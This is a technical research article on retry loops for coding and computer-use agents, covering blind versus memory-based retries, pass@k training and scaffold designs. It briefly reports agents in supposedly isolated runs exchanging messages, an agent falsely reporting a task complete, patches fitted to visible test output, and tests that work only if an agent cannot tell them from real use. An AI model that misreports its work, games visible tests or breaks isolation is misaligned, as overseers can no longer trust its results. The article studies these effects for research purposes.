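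These advantages depend on the attempt having failed because the idea was wrong, rather than because of bad luck. If the agent implements the right fix correctly only half the time, A and B are equally likely to be right after A fails once. Repeating A, switching to B and remembering the failure then all give a 45% chance of success over two attempts. If the agent implements fixes even less reliably, repeating A is the best policy. Supporters of blind retries are therefore right when failures are mostly bad luck, but not when they mostly reflect a wrong diagnosis.

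### Retrying until a fix works

Some loops have no cap and continue until the verifier accepts an answer. The aim is then to minimize the expected number of attempts. Return to the example in which the agent implements every fix correctly. If fix i is right and a blind agent chooses it with probability qᵢ, it needs 1/qᵢ attempts on average. When the fixes have probabilities cᵢ of being right, the expected number of attempts is therefore

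c₁/q₁ + c₂/q₂ + c₃/q₃

Suppose the agent moves a small probability e from fix B to fix A. The expected number of attempts falls by about e·c₁/q₁² because A is tried more often, and rises by about e·c₂/q₂² because B is tried less often. At the best mixture these changes cancel out, so cᵢ/qᵢ² is the same for every fix, and qᵢ is proportional to the square root of cᵢ. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) derived this square-root rule for a screening problem.

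For the three fixes, the square roots are 0.775, 0.548 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 47%, 33% and 19%. The expected number of attempts is the square of the sum of the roots, which is 2.68. An agent with memory tries A, then B, then C, and needs 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 attempts on average.

Choosing each fix with a probability equal to its chance of being right takes three attempts on average, as does choosing all three equally often. Always choosing A is much worse, because the loop never ends in the 40% of cases where A is wrong. A small amount of variety may not be enough, since an agent that chooses A 95% of the time, B 4% and C 1% still needs about 18 attempts on average.

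Sampling at temperature 2 makes each token's probability proportional to the square root of its probability at temperature 1. If the model chose its fix with a single token, and its probabilities at temperature 1 matched the true chances, sampling that token at temperature 2 would follow the square-root rule exactly. But a real fix contains many tokens, and a high temperature also makes errors in the code more likely. The useful variety is in the choice of fix, so a developer who simply raises the temperature may get more varied fixes that are less competently written.

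### Small risks over many attempts

The risk of harm also grows with repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of doing something that a reset cannot undo, such as deleting a shared database. The chance that this happens at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 - 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An agent that judges each attempt separately may accept the 1% risk every time, even though the developer would not accept a total risk of 18%.

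Stopping at the first success reduces the average risk. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of whether it causes harm, the agent makes about 3.3 attempts on average and the chance of harm is also about 3.3%. But on tasks the agent cannot solve, it uses all 20 attempts and the risk is the full 18%. Much of the overall risk can therefore come from these tasks.

Tewolde and colleagues show that when an action becomes slightly more likely throughout an information set, the first-order change in expected payoff is proportional to the expected number of visits times the average effect of taking the action once. With 20 visits, a small increase in the risk per attempt therefore has about 20 times the effect it would have on a single attempt.

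Repeated runs can also reveal such risks before deployment. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, point out that tests in simulation depend on the agent being unable to tell them from real use. If the agent can't tell them apart, its rate of harmful actions should be the same in both. Even then, 20 tests would have an 82% chance of missing a harmful action that occurs in 1% of runs. A developer would need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

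### What training would teach

Training can set the policy for all blind attempts in advance. In the three-fix example, reinforcement learning that rewards each attempt separately favours A and gradually removes B from the policy, since A works twice as often.

Training on pass@k instead rewards a group of k attempts if at least one succeeds, so a successful attempt changes the reward only when all the others fail. With k = 2, the best policy in the example is the mixture of two-thirds A and one-third B. When k is 4 or more, the best policy also includes C.

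The two objectives conflict only when the model cannot tell which task needs which fix. If training used a single bug, both rewards would teach the model to write the fix for that bug every time. With 100 bugs that have the same symptoms, 60 might need fix A, 30 fix B and 10 fix C. A model trained on single attempts always tries A, so it solves 60 of them however often it retries. A model trained on pairs of attempts chooses between A and B at random, and on average solves 50 on the first attempt and 70 within two. If the model learns to recognize which bugs need B, it no longer has to choose at random, so better diagnosis can raise the results for both one attempt and several.

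Pass@k also puts more weight on hard tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, a small increase in p raises the chance of at least one success in k attempts by k(1-p)^(k-1) times that increase. For k = 4, this factor is 3.4 at p = 5% and 0.5 at p = 50%. The same improvement is therefore worth almost seven times as much on the harder task, whereas under a reward for single attempts it is worth the same on both.

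This account fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that agents trained on separate attempts gained little from extra attempts. Agents trained across linked attempts gained more, but they had a memory of their failures, so their gains do not show how much pass@k training would help a blind agent.

In the three-fix example, training by small improvements can in principle find the best mixture. Each further increase in a fix's probability is worth less than the last, so no inferior mixture exists where every small change makes things worse. In practice, however, the model learns only from fixes it tries. If it writes B once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include B less than 1% of the time. Training therefore works better if it begins while the model still tries a variety of fixes.

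Real repairs can be harder because they involve several decisions. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the reward is 2 for going right at two successive decisions and 1 for going left at both, and mismatched choices are punished. An agent that always goes left cannot gain by changing either decision alone. Training can get stuck in the same way on a bug that needs matching edits in two files, because either edit alone fails.

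Finding the best memoryless policy is computationally hard in general, so researchers often settle for policies that no small change can improve. Tewolde and colleagues compared methods for finding such policies on 61 decision problems with imperfect recall. Regret matching, a family of methods that give more probability to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds, was often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient methods, and the policies it found were at least as good. However, these problems had explicit decision trees, and a language model has far too many possible outputs to list in one.

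The value of k in training should also match how people will use the agent. If the scaffold runs only one attempt, a model trained for pairs of attempts succeeds 50% of the time in the example, compared with 60% for an ordinary model. The model trained for pairs also needs a verifier to benefit from its variety. Without one, the scaffold may receive A from one attempt and B from the other, and choosing between them at random gives the right answer only 50% of the time.

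## Which designs stop attempts from being the same decision

Two attempts are the same decision if the agent chooses with the same probabilities in both, even if random sampling produces different fixes. A developer can test a retry design by asking whether the agent's choice can depend on which attempt it is in, and whether it can depend on what earlier attempts did.

Both questions concern what the agent has seen when it chooses an action. This context, x, includes the prompt and the output of any commands the agent has run so far. The model chooses action a with probability π(a | x), so two attempts with the same x have the same probabilities. Changing x makes a different decision possible but doesn't guarantee one, since the change may not affect the probabilities.

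### Telling attempts apart and knowing what was tried

An agent can pass one part of the test without passing the other. If the prompt contains an attempt counter, the agent can tell its third attempt from its second, but it does not know what it wrote in either earlier attempt. If the prompt shows only the latest failed fix, the agent knows what it last tried but may not know which attempt it is on. For example, if its first two attempts are both fix A, its third starts from the same context as its second, so it knows that A failed but not how many times.

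An attempt counter is enough to end absentmindedness, so the agent can work through a set list of fixes, one per attempt, instead of choosing at random. But the agent still lacks perfect recall, because it cannot see its earlier actions.

That gap matters when the agent does not stick to its list. In the example with three candidate fixes, suppose the agent plans to try A and then B, but writes B on the first attempt 10% of the time. With only a counter, it tries B again in those cases and never tries A, so its overall chance of success within two attempts is 84%. An agent that sees which fix failed switches to the other one, so its chance stays at 90%.

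Information from earlier attempts can also help an agent that does not know what those attempts tried. Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, had a model extract facts from each attempt at a database question and gave them to later attempts. On two sets of questions, 70–77% of the later attempts skipped the command that lists the database's tables, compared with 4–5% without the facts. The facts had no clear effect on accuracy. Such facts can also record failures, such as a query that did not work, but the later attempts skipped the command because they already knew the tables.

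### The test applied to each design

The table assumes that the scaffold fully resets the workspace before each attempt.

| Design | Can the choice depend on which attempt it is? | Can it depend on what earlier attempts did? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry, temperature 0 | No | No | The context is the same, so the output is too, apart from numerical noise. |
| Blind retry with sampling | No | No | Each attempt is a new draw from the same probabilities. |
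| New random seed | No | No | The seed changes the draw, but the model never sees it. |
| Varied prompts | Yes, if no prompt repeats | No | The prompts differ, but the scaffold chooses them without using earlier results. |
| Attempt counter | Yes | Only by inference | The agent can work out what it did only if it follows a fixed plan. |
| Bare notice without a number | Only first or later | Only that one failed | Every retry gets the same notice. |
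| Digest of the last attempt | Usually | In part | It shows errors and changed files, but not the edit. |
| Lesson from the last attempt | Usually | In part | It contains only what the model chose to write down. |
| Transcript of the last attempt | Usually | Yes, for that attempt | It shows the actions themselves, unless the scaffold cuts them. |
| Memory capped at N lessons | For certain only on the first N attempts | Only the last N | After that, every attempt sees N lessons, and old combinations can return. |
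| Tree search | Between nodes, not between siblings | Along the same path | Other branches count only if the scaffold shares their results. |
| Parallel reflective loops | Not on first attempts | Only within each loop | All loops start from the same context. |

A scaffold can also prevent repeats by filtering the agent's output, without showing the agent its earlier attempts. *Agent Alpha* (2026), a tree-search design for agents that operate a computer screen, rejects a proposed action if it does the same thing as one already accepted at the same node. Two clicks a couple of pixels apart on the same download button count as one action. If only one sensible action exists, the search creates fewer branches.

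This works well for clicks because the scaffold can detect duplicates fairly easily. Duplicates are much harder to detect in code, where two patches can look different but contain the same mistaken fix.

### Randomness the agent cannot control

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) shows how repetitive retries can become without sampling. A model with half a billion parameters worked on 24 simulated office tasks at temperature 0, with up to six steps per task. With the ordinary transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed on that task.

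When the scaffold deleted each failed step, so that the next one began from the same context, the share of repeated steps rose to 80%. This is close to the maximum of 83%, since an agent that fails the same way six times in a row repeats itself on five of the six. Gumaan limits the finding to deterministic decoding, because sampling would make some of the retries differ.

Numerical noise makes attempts vary a little even at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times on the same prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. With software that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

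A developer can also remove this noise by accident. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests storing and reusing a model's responses to make agent programs repeatable. If a developer does this to save money, a blind retry will reuse the stored responses and repeat the failed attempt.

Sampling at a higher temperature varies the words more reliably than the decision. *LiTS* (2026), which describes the search software that Li and Tao used, reports a crossword test in which the scaffold raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 when it detected a duplicate action. Of the actions from 127 model calls, 81.1% were still duplicates. The search failed even when the scaffold used the correct answers to score the candidates, because there were too few different candidates to choose from.

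Varied prompts can change the probabilities a model samples from. *PathWise* (2026), a system in which agents design problem-solving rules, adds phrases to its prompts that encourage exploration. It also shuffles the list of earlier designs, because models tend to pick those near the top.

In a retry loop, a developer could tell one agent to look for the bug in the parser and the next to look in the cache. The two attempts would then be different decisions, even though neither agent knows about the other. Choosing the instructions at random is less reliable because two agents may get the same one.

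### Records that hardly change the next attempt

Ye and colleagues used the bare notice for a single retry. In a longer loop, the same notice would distinguish the first attempt from the later ones, but the second and third would start from identical contexts unless the notice included the attempt number.

A digest can have the same weakness if the scaffold keeps only the latest one. Two attempts that change the same file and fail with the same error produce the same digest, even if their edits differ considerably. In the Tornado case, every attempt that stopped without an edit would have produced nearly the same digest.

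Lessons rarely match word for word, because the model samples a new one each time. But two lessons may give the same cause in different words, such as an inverted check in `tornado/ioloop.py` and a reversed condition in the same place. The agent then has almost the same reasons for choosing each fix, even though the contexts are worded differently. Zhou and colleagues found that lessons on WebShop, a simulated store, were often too generic to be useful, and that the agent tended to get stuck.

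A developer can check whether two lessons lead to different decisions by running several attempts from each and comparing the fixes. If both lessons lead to each change about equally often, the attempts are still nearly the same decision, even if the lessons look different.

Transcripts avoid much of this problem because they contain the actions themselves, but shortening them can bring it back. Ye and colleagues kept only the beginning and end of each long message, so a long edit could lose its middle, which may be the part that distinguished it from the previous attempt.

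### How a capped memory goes in circles

A cap on the number of lessons can return the agent to a context it has already seen. Suppose a bug has five candidate fixes, A to E, and only E works. The agent always tries the most plausible fix that its lessons do not rule out, and the scaffold keeps only the last three lessons.

| Attempt | Fixes the lessons rule out | Next fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
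| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | A, B | C |
| 4 | A, B, C | D |
| 5 | B, C, D | A |
| 6 | C, D, A | B |
| 7 | D, A, B | C |
| 8 | A, B, C | D |

On the fifth attempt, the agent no longer has the lesson about A, so it tries A again. The eighth attempt starts with the same three lessons as the fourth, so the agent keeps repeating the same four fixes and never reaches E. Real lessons would vary in wording, and sampling might eventually break the cycle, but the agent has no record that would lead it to E.

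Shinn and colleagues kept at most three lessons in the prompt on ALFWorld, so the last of the 12 attempts had only the lessons from the ninth, tenth and eleventh. This is partly offset because the prompt for writing a new lesson includes the earlier ones, so the model can repeat an old warning before the scaffold drops it. A short running list of rejected fixes would preserve those warnings more reliably.

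Such caps are still in use. The Reflexion agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps at most three lessons and can add one after every action, so an early lesson may disappear before the attempt ends.

### Siblings and parallel first attempts

Tree search gives different nodes different contexts, but the children of one node usually come from the same context. In LATS, the lessons from failed attempts do not make the siblings' contexts differ, because all the siblings see the same lessons, and no lessons exist yet on the first pass through the tree.

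A design can use information about other branches to choose a node but leave that information out of the context at that node. In *TreeFlex*, the model chooses where to continue using a short entry for every node in the tree. The scaffold then restores only the text or notes along the path to the chosen node, which excludes its siblings' attempts.

Li and Tao tested showing each sibling the actions and results of the siblings before it. They used beam search, which extends several candidates at each step and keeps the best, on 69 questions about a database of linked facts. They had chosen 60 of these questions because a single attempt got them wrong. Without the extra information, siblings often proposed the same action. Adding it raised the share of questions the search answered correctly from 7.2% to 27.5%, which is strong evidence that repeated proposals were limiting the search's accuracy.

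In Monte Carlo tree search, showing siblings to one another raised accuracy from 23.2% to 34.8% on the same 69 questions, but led to one fewer correct answer on each of two smaller database benchmarks. Li and Tao suggest that this kind of search already varies its actions enough by returning to earlier nodes. That may explain the two small losses, but it doesn't fit the 11.6-point gain.

Running several reflective loops in parallel has a similar weakness. Their first attempts are blind, because no loop has a failure to learn from yet. If the model has a 95% chance of starting with a particular wrong edit, four parallel loops will all start with it 81% of the time. They will then probably write similar lessons, so their second attempts will be nearly the same decision too.

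An agent that chooses without randomness wastes even more attempts. In the three-fix example, four parallel loops of two attempts each would all try A and then B. Together they would succeed 90% of the time using up to eight attempts, while a single loop would always succeed within three.

Tewolde and colleagues describe the same problem for a content recommendation system whose copies run on many phones and cannot share results for a day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the developer learns very little, so the copies should choose at random. Random choices may still coincide, so a developer running parallel agents can do better by assigning each loop a different starting idea.

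### What the workspace reveals

A retry from the original prompt stops being blind if the agent finds traces of earlier attempts in the workspace, because x then differs between attempts.

Some traces in the workspace tell the agent more than others. A half-finished edit shows part of what an earlier attempt tried, while a build file with a recent timestamp may show only that someone has already built the project. Many systems also give each container (an isolated copy of the workspace) a random name. The name distinguishes the attempts but doesn't reveal their order or what they did. An agent could still use it to vary its choices, for example by trying A if the name ends in an even digit and B if it ends in an odd one.

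Attempts can influence one another through anything they share outside the workspace, such as a database, a package cache or a remote code repository. This can happen even if the files are reset between attempts or each parallel attempt has its own copy of the project. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

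A leak may help an agent solve its task, but it makes the results harder to interpret because the developer may treat attempts as independent when some had access to earlier work. The leak can also help only some attempts, since not every attempt will look in the right place. Ye and colleagues reduced the risk by running commands in a sandbox without network access. Comparing the full workspace before each attempt would catch leftover files, but not leaks through shared services.

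### When sameness does little harm

If one fix is almost always right, the agent has little to gain from trying another. Suppose fix A is right 95% of the time and the agent can write it without error. An agent that always chooses A succeeds 95% of the time, so even a perfect record of earlier failures can raise that rate by at most five percentage points.

Repeating the same decision can matter as soon as the agent has two attempts. In the three-fix example, memory adds 20 points over the best blind mixture with two attempts and 14 with four, because more blind attempts make up for some of the missing information. A low cap on attempts limits the loss when first attempts usually succeed. If 90% of tasks pass on the first attempt, better retries can raise the overall rate by at most ten points. A short loop also avoids some problems, since a memory that holds three lessons drops nothing before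 the fifth attempt.

Removing repeats may also achieve little if something else is causing the failures. When Gumaan's scaffold blocked the exact text of failed actions, repeats fell from 31% to 8% of failed actions, but the share of tasks the agent solved stayed at 42%. One reason is that 18% of the agent's actions were ordinary prose where the scaffold expected a tool call, a problem that blocking repeats could not fix.

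Making the same decision on every attempt is also less serious if failed attempts do no lasting damage. In a sandbox that the scaffold can fully reset, repetition wastes only time and compute. When damage can persist, small risks add up over many attempts, and an agent that cannot tell its attempts apart cannot take the earlier ones into account. The scaffold can count the attempts and stop the loop, even if the agent never learns which attempt it is on.

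## Does seeing the failure help the next attempt?

Showing an agent a record of its failure changes its next attempt but doesn't necessarily improve it. To measure the record's effect, researchers have to retry the same failed tasks with and without it, starting from the same clean files. Ye and colleagues did this with their Python bugs, and their results lean towards showing the agent its failure. Two other works seem to point the other way, but neither compares a record with a blind retry from clean files. One is a benchmark in which agents did worst when they saw everything a failed attempt had done. The other is a mathematical model in which each failure contaminates the context of later attempts.

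### 181 failures, each retried five ways

Ye and colleagues started from BugsInPy, a public collection of 501 bugs in Python projects. They kept 75 whose tests reliably failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code, and whose issue text did not give away the fix. The model, gpt-5.4-mini, made six first attempts at each bug. Of these attempts, 268 succeeded, 181 failed, and one was lost to a provider error.

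All four reflective retries of a failure began with the same notice that an earlier attempt had failed. One retry then received a shortened transcript of that attempt, and another received a lesson the model had written from the same shortened transcript. Comparing these two retries shows what summarizing adds.

| What the retry received | Succeeded | Gain over a blind retry | 95% confidence interval |
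|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | | |
| Digest | 35.4% | 5.5 points | -1.2 to 12.8 |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 7.2 points | -2.3 to 17.4 |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 9.4 points | -0.5 to 18.9 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 9.9 points | 1.5 to 19.1 |

Agents did better with each of the four records than with none, but no gain was statistically significant after correcting for the four comparisons. Without that correction, the interval for the lesson and digest together excludes zero, but testing four records makes it more likely that one will look helpful by chance. The results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 20 points, so a record is unlikely to do much harm in this setting.

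The estimates also changed a lot as the data came in. Technical problems interrupted the experiment, so 46 of the planned 75 bugs finished before the rest. On those 46, the transcript improved results by 18.6 points, which was significant even after the correction. On the other 29, it worsened them by 5.9 points. If the researchers had stopped at 46 bugs, they would have reported a strong effect.

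The lesson scored 1.7 points below the transcript, with an interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 points better, so summarizing the failure had no visible benefit over showing the transcript. Jiang and colleagues found that short reflections beat transcripts on Sokoban and Minesweeper, but they had trained their agent to learn across attempts.

In 92.8% of cases, the lessons named a file that the official fix changes. But when the failed attempt had edited something, its edits already included such a file 95% of the time, compared with 96% for the lessons. Retries succeeded only slightly more often when the lesson listed a correct file first (37.6%, compared with 34.8% otherwise). Ye and colleagues did not check whether the diagnoses were correct.

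### Fewer retries that change nothing

Blind retries and retries with a transcript differed most clearly in how often the agent edited code. Of the 181 blind retries, 56 ended without a change to any Python source file. The agent declared the task done in 22 of these and ran out of responses in 21. With a transcript, only 25 retries ended without an edit, and the agent declared the task done in four of them.

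When an agent edited files, seeing the record of the failed attempt made little difference to which files it changed. In each of the five versions, 94% to 98% of the retries with edits changed a file that the official fix also changes. Most of the official fixes change only one source file, so this overlap is less impressive than it sounds. Among retries that edited a file changed by the official fix, 44.3% of the blind ones and 46.4% of those with a transcript succeeded.

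The difference in how often retries edited a right file accounts for most of the transcript's advantage. Blind retries edited a right file 67.4% of the time and succeeded in 44.3% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 30%. Retries with the transcript edited one 84.5% of the time and succeeded in 46.4% of those cases, for an overall rate of 39%. If blind retries had edited a right file 84.5% of the time and still succeeded in 44.3% of those cases, their overall rate would have been about 37%. This arithmetic only describes the results, since the extra retries that edited something may have been on easier or harder bugs. Ye and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the data.

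If the pattern holds, showing the agent its transcript helped mainly by keeping it from giving up, and much less by improving its repairs. The benefit may be smaller under looser limits. The agent had only eight responses per attempt and used low reasoning effort, so some of the original attempts failed because it ran out of responses rather than because it chose a wrong fix.

### The notice, the transcript and a larger model

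Every record begins with a notice that the last attempt failed. That notice alone might explain the whole effect, since an agent that has read it has reason not to declare the task done without working on it. To test this, Ye and colleagues ran a new set of retries in which some agents saw only the notice. The retries covered the failures of gpt-5.4-mini and the 85 failures of the larger gpt-5.4, which had solved 365 of its 450 first attempts.

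| What the retry received | gpt-5.4-mini, 156 failures | gpt-5.4, 85 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 48% |
| Notice only | 31% | 41% |
| Lesson | 37% | 47% |
| Transcript | 43% | 58% |

The smaller model succeeded 12.2 points more often when shown the transcript than when given the notice alone (interval 4.2 to 20.0). This was the only significant result among the experiment's twelve planned comparisons, and the run it comes from stopped early, after 156 of the 181 failures. The gap was larger for gpt-5.4, at 16.5 points, but its interval started at zero.

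The notice by itself had no detectable effect on either model. It did not clearly make the agents edit more often, and gpt-5.4 solved fewer bugs with it than without it, though that difference could easily be chance. So the transcript probably helps because of what it contains. The evidence that the lesson's content helps is weaker, because both models did only about six points better with the lesson than with the notice, which could be noise.

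An earlier run with gpt-5.4 gave similar results. Blind retries succeeded 43.5% of the time. The transcript added 10.6 points and the lesson again added slightly less, 7.1, each with a margin of error of nearly 20 points. Blind retries of the same 85 failures succeeded 48% of the time in the later run, and that difference between runs is about half as large as the effects under study.

The transcript's estimated gain was about the same for gpt-5.4 and the smaller model. A stronger model might gain less from a record of its failed attempt because it gives up less often. Only 17.6% of gpt-5.4's blind retries ended without an edit, compared with 30.9% for the smaller model. There were too few failures to tell whether the gain shrinks as models improve.

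### Repairs that fail other tests

A patch can pass the tests that revealed the bug and still fail others. Ye and colleagues later ran each of gpt-5.4-mini's successful patches from the main experiment against the project's full test suite, looking for tests that the official fix passes and the patch fails.

| What the retry received | Successful retries | Failed other tests | Gain over a blind retry, full suite |
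|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 3 | |
| Digest | 64 | 9 | 2.2 points |
| Lesson | 67 | 3 | 7.2 points |
| Transcript | 71 | 11 | 5.0 points |
| Lesson and digest | 72 | 16 | 2.8 points |

The lesson and digest together had the largest gain on the original tests, but more than a fifth of those patches failed other tests. When the other tests were counted, the lesson alone kept its whole gain and moved ahead of the transcript.

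One possible reason is that the digest and the transcript contain the test output from the failed patch, while a lesson contains only the model's summary. An agent that sees exactly how its last patch failed a test may write the next one to satisfy that test.

The counts are too small to establish this, and none of the gains on the full suite is statistically significant. Some of the failures are also trivial. Many tests in black, a code formatter, check that black's own source code is formatted correctly, and some in tqdm, a progress-bar library, measure timing. Without those two kinds of test, the gains are 6.7 points for the lesson and 6.1 for the transcript, nearly a tie.

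Checking repairs against tests the agent hasn't seen still matters in a retry loop. Showing the agent test output from a failed attempt may raise its pass rate on those tests by more than it raises the share of correct repairs, and scoring attempts only on those tests would hide the difference.

### How many bugs a firm answer would take

The study's 181 failures come from only 52 bugs, and 62 of the failures are from black. Retries of the same failure also tend to succeed or fail together, so the 181 failures provide less information than 181 separate bugs would.

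Ye and colleagues estimate that a study would need 106 to 210 bugs with failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gain, or 150 to 299 if it tests four records at once and corrects for the multiple comparisons. Detecting a ten-point gain would take about half as many. Only about 70% of their bugs produced any failures, so detecting a seven-point gain this reliably would require two to six times their 75 bugs. Adding more bugs would help more than retrying each failure more times.

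*VRL-Bench* (2026) compares blind retries, Reflexion and a memory method called VEX² on computer-control tasks, with up to six trials each. With all three models, VEX² needed fewer trials on average than blind retries, saving 0.01 to 0.18 trials on MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks, and 0.23 to 0.49 on WebShop, a simulated store. Most of the difference in results came from tasks that only one of the two methods solved, rather than from solving the same tasks sooner. These gains are modest, but they are in the same direction as those on Python bugs.

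### Starting from another model's failed workspace

The opposite view often comes from *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) by Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory. Letta had the small model gpt-4o-mini attempt Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks and kept the failed attempts. Five stronger models took over where those attempts had stopped. They solved 11.2% of tasks on average, compared with 26.3% when they started Terminal-Bench tasks from scratch.

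Letta also varied what the new agent learned about the failed attempt. Performance fell when the agent received only the altered workspace, fell further when Letta added a summary of the earlier actions, and was worst with the full list of actions. Letta calls this context pollution and concludes that models are often "distracted or misled by failed trajectories".

But the agents in this experiment started in the workspace gpt-4o-mini had left, with whatever it had broken, overwritten or left half finished. That alone significantly lowered their scores, even without any information about the earlier attempt. Letta did not test a reflective retry with a transcript, where the agent sees the full action history and the original files are restored. The history may have done harm because it led the agent to continue the failed work in the workspace, which it would be less likely to do in a clean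 one.

The failures also came from a weaker model, gpt-4o-mini. A stronger model might never have made those mistakes, so it can learn little about its own weaknesses from the transcript. But developers usually retry a failed attempt with the same model, so the transcript contains that model's own errors.

Part of the drop from 26.3% to 11.2% may come from task selection, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that gpt-4o-mini could solve. If the 26.3% covers all Terminal-Bench tasks, selection could explain the entire drop only if gpt-4o-mini had solved at least 17% of them. That seems high for such a small model, since GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start. So selection probably doesn't explain most of the drop, but the drop combines the harm from the workspace with the harm from the record.

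The models' ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third on the failed workspaces, where GPT-5 came first. The workshop paper *Recovery-Bench* takes this as a sign that recovering from failure is a separate ability. At the least, the change in ranking is a reason not to choose a model for recovery work by its clean-start score.

A later experiment used the benchmark with much newer models but provides little evidence about recovery. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three versions of GPT-5.6 on 12 of the failed states, for 864 runs. When they chose the recovery action after trying each one once, success rates ranged from 1.4% to 8.3%, depending on the version. But the model broke the output protocol in 487 of the runs, and only 364 produced a result from the verifier. The low rates may therefore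 mostly reflect a poor fit between the models and the test software.

### Agents that resume their own failures

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, removed one of these complications by having agents continue from their own failed attempts. Six agents did long tasks on a simulated desktop, using both the screen and the command line. When an attempt failed, the researchers located the step that caused the failure and restored the computer to its state at that step or up to 25 steps later. The same agent then continued with its earlier actions in its context, but no warning that anything was wrong.

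In one example, a user asks for his usual order from a salad restaurant. The model Kimi-K3 fails to open the order history at step 3 and builds on that mistake for another 40 steps. It then reports that the order is complete.

GPT 5.5 did best, but it solved only 25.5% of tasks, even though a task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The agents noticed the inherited error at most 44% of the time, and usually much less often. Noticing it did not help much. Averaged over the six agents, runs that recognized the error succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for runs that missed it. Agents often identified the problem but left the damaged files or records as they were, or repaired only some of them.

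This suggests that part of the difficulty is in repairing the mistake rather than diagnosing it. An agent that starts again in a clean workspace doesn't have to find and undo every consequence of its mistake. But Hu and colleagues did not retry these failures from a clean start, so their study doesn't show how many points a reset would have gained. GPT 5.5 solved 85.0% of the simpler tasks from which the researchers built the long ones, but that is not a fair comparison, because the long tasks are harder and the test includes only failures.

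Training can improve recovery without a reset. Hu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 8,600 examples of failed attempts followed by successful repairs. The trained model detected 35.2% of inherited errors, up from 19.9%, compared with 23.6% after training on the same amount of successful work. It also solved 24.5% of the simpler tasks within three runs from a clean start, up from 9.2%.

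*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model in a similar way, having it continue from its own failed command-line sessions. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%, again from clean starts. These results suggest that models without this training are bad at continuing from a failure partly because they have rarely been trained to do it. Most training data for computer-use agents consists of attempts in which nothing goes wrong.

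### Yang's contamination model

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives the pessimistic view a mathematical form. An agent has to complete a chain of T tool calls, all of which must succeed. In a clean context, each call fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, the record of that failure stays in the context and raises the probability to ε₁. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1-ε₀)^T and every later one with the lower probability p₁ = (1-ε₁)^T. The chance of success within K attempts is

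p₀ + (1-p₀)[1-(1-p₁)^(K-1)]

The first term is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The second is the chance that it fails and at least one of the remaining K-1 attempts succeeds. With p₀ = 50% and p₁ = 20%, at least one of three attempts succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 87.5% if every attempt had a clean context.

The formula is correct given its assumptions, the main one being that a failure in the context always makes the next attempt worse. Yang's advice to clear the context before every retry follows directly from that assumption. Whether the advice is right depends on p₁ being lower than p₀ for the same task, which has to be tested with data.

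Yang's evidence comes from the *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* by the company Verdent, whose coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt at every task had a 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to contamination and calculates that p₁ is 11.3%. With that value, the model matches the data with an error below 0.001.

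That match doesn't test the model, because p₀ comes from the first figure and p₁ is then chosen to match the second. The model would have fitted almost any result.

Differences in task difficulty can explain the same figures without any contamination. Suppose the agent succeeds 93.7% of the time on each of 81.2% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If no attempt affects another, it will solve 0.812 × 0.937 = 76.1% of all tasks on the first attempt and 0.812 × (1-0.063³) = 81.2% within three attempts.

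More data could distinguish the two explanations. The contamination model predicts 78.8% after two attempts and 91.9% after ten, while the unequal-tasks explanation predicts 80.9% and 81.2%. Even if one curve fit the data better, that would not show what the agent had seen.

Yang's calculation can indicate contamination even in independent runs, where none is possible. In Huang's replay of separately recorded OpenHands runs, coverage rose from 59.7% with one attempt to 68.5% with three. The order of those runs was arbitrary, so none could have contaminated the next. Yang's calculation still gives them a p₁ of 11.6%, almost the same as for Verdent's agent. Yang's paper also includes two agents that made independent attempts, and their results differed from the simple prediction by 35 and 37 points. Yang attributes those gaps to differences in task difficulty, but does not consider that the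 same differences could explain the smaller gap in Verdent's figures.

It is also unclear whether Verdent's attempts shared a context. Verdent describes them as up to "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and compares them to how developers experiment "through iterative trials and rollbacks". A rollback undoes changes, so this wording fits a reset at least as well as a continued conversation. Only Yang's paper uses the label "same context".

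The Python bugs offer a better test because the researchers controlled the context. The success rate fell from 60% on first attempts to 39.2% on retries with a transcript, but blind retries of the same failures did even worse. The drop therefore came from survivor selection, since the bugs left to retry tended to be the harder ones, and the transcript, if anything, made it smaller. Yang's model would count the same drop as heavy contamination.

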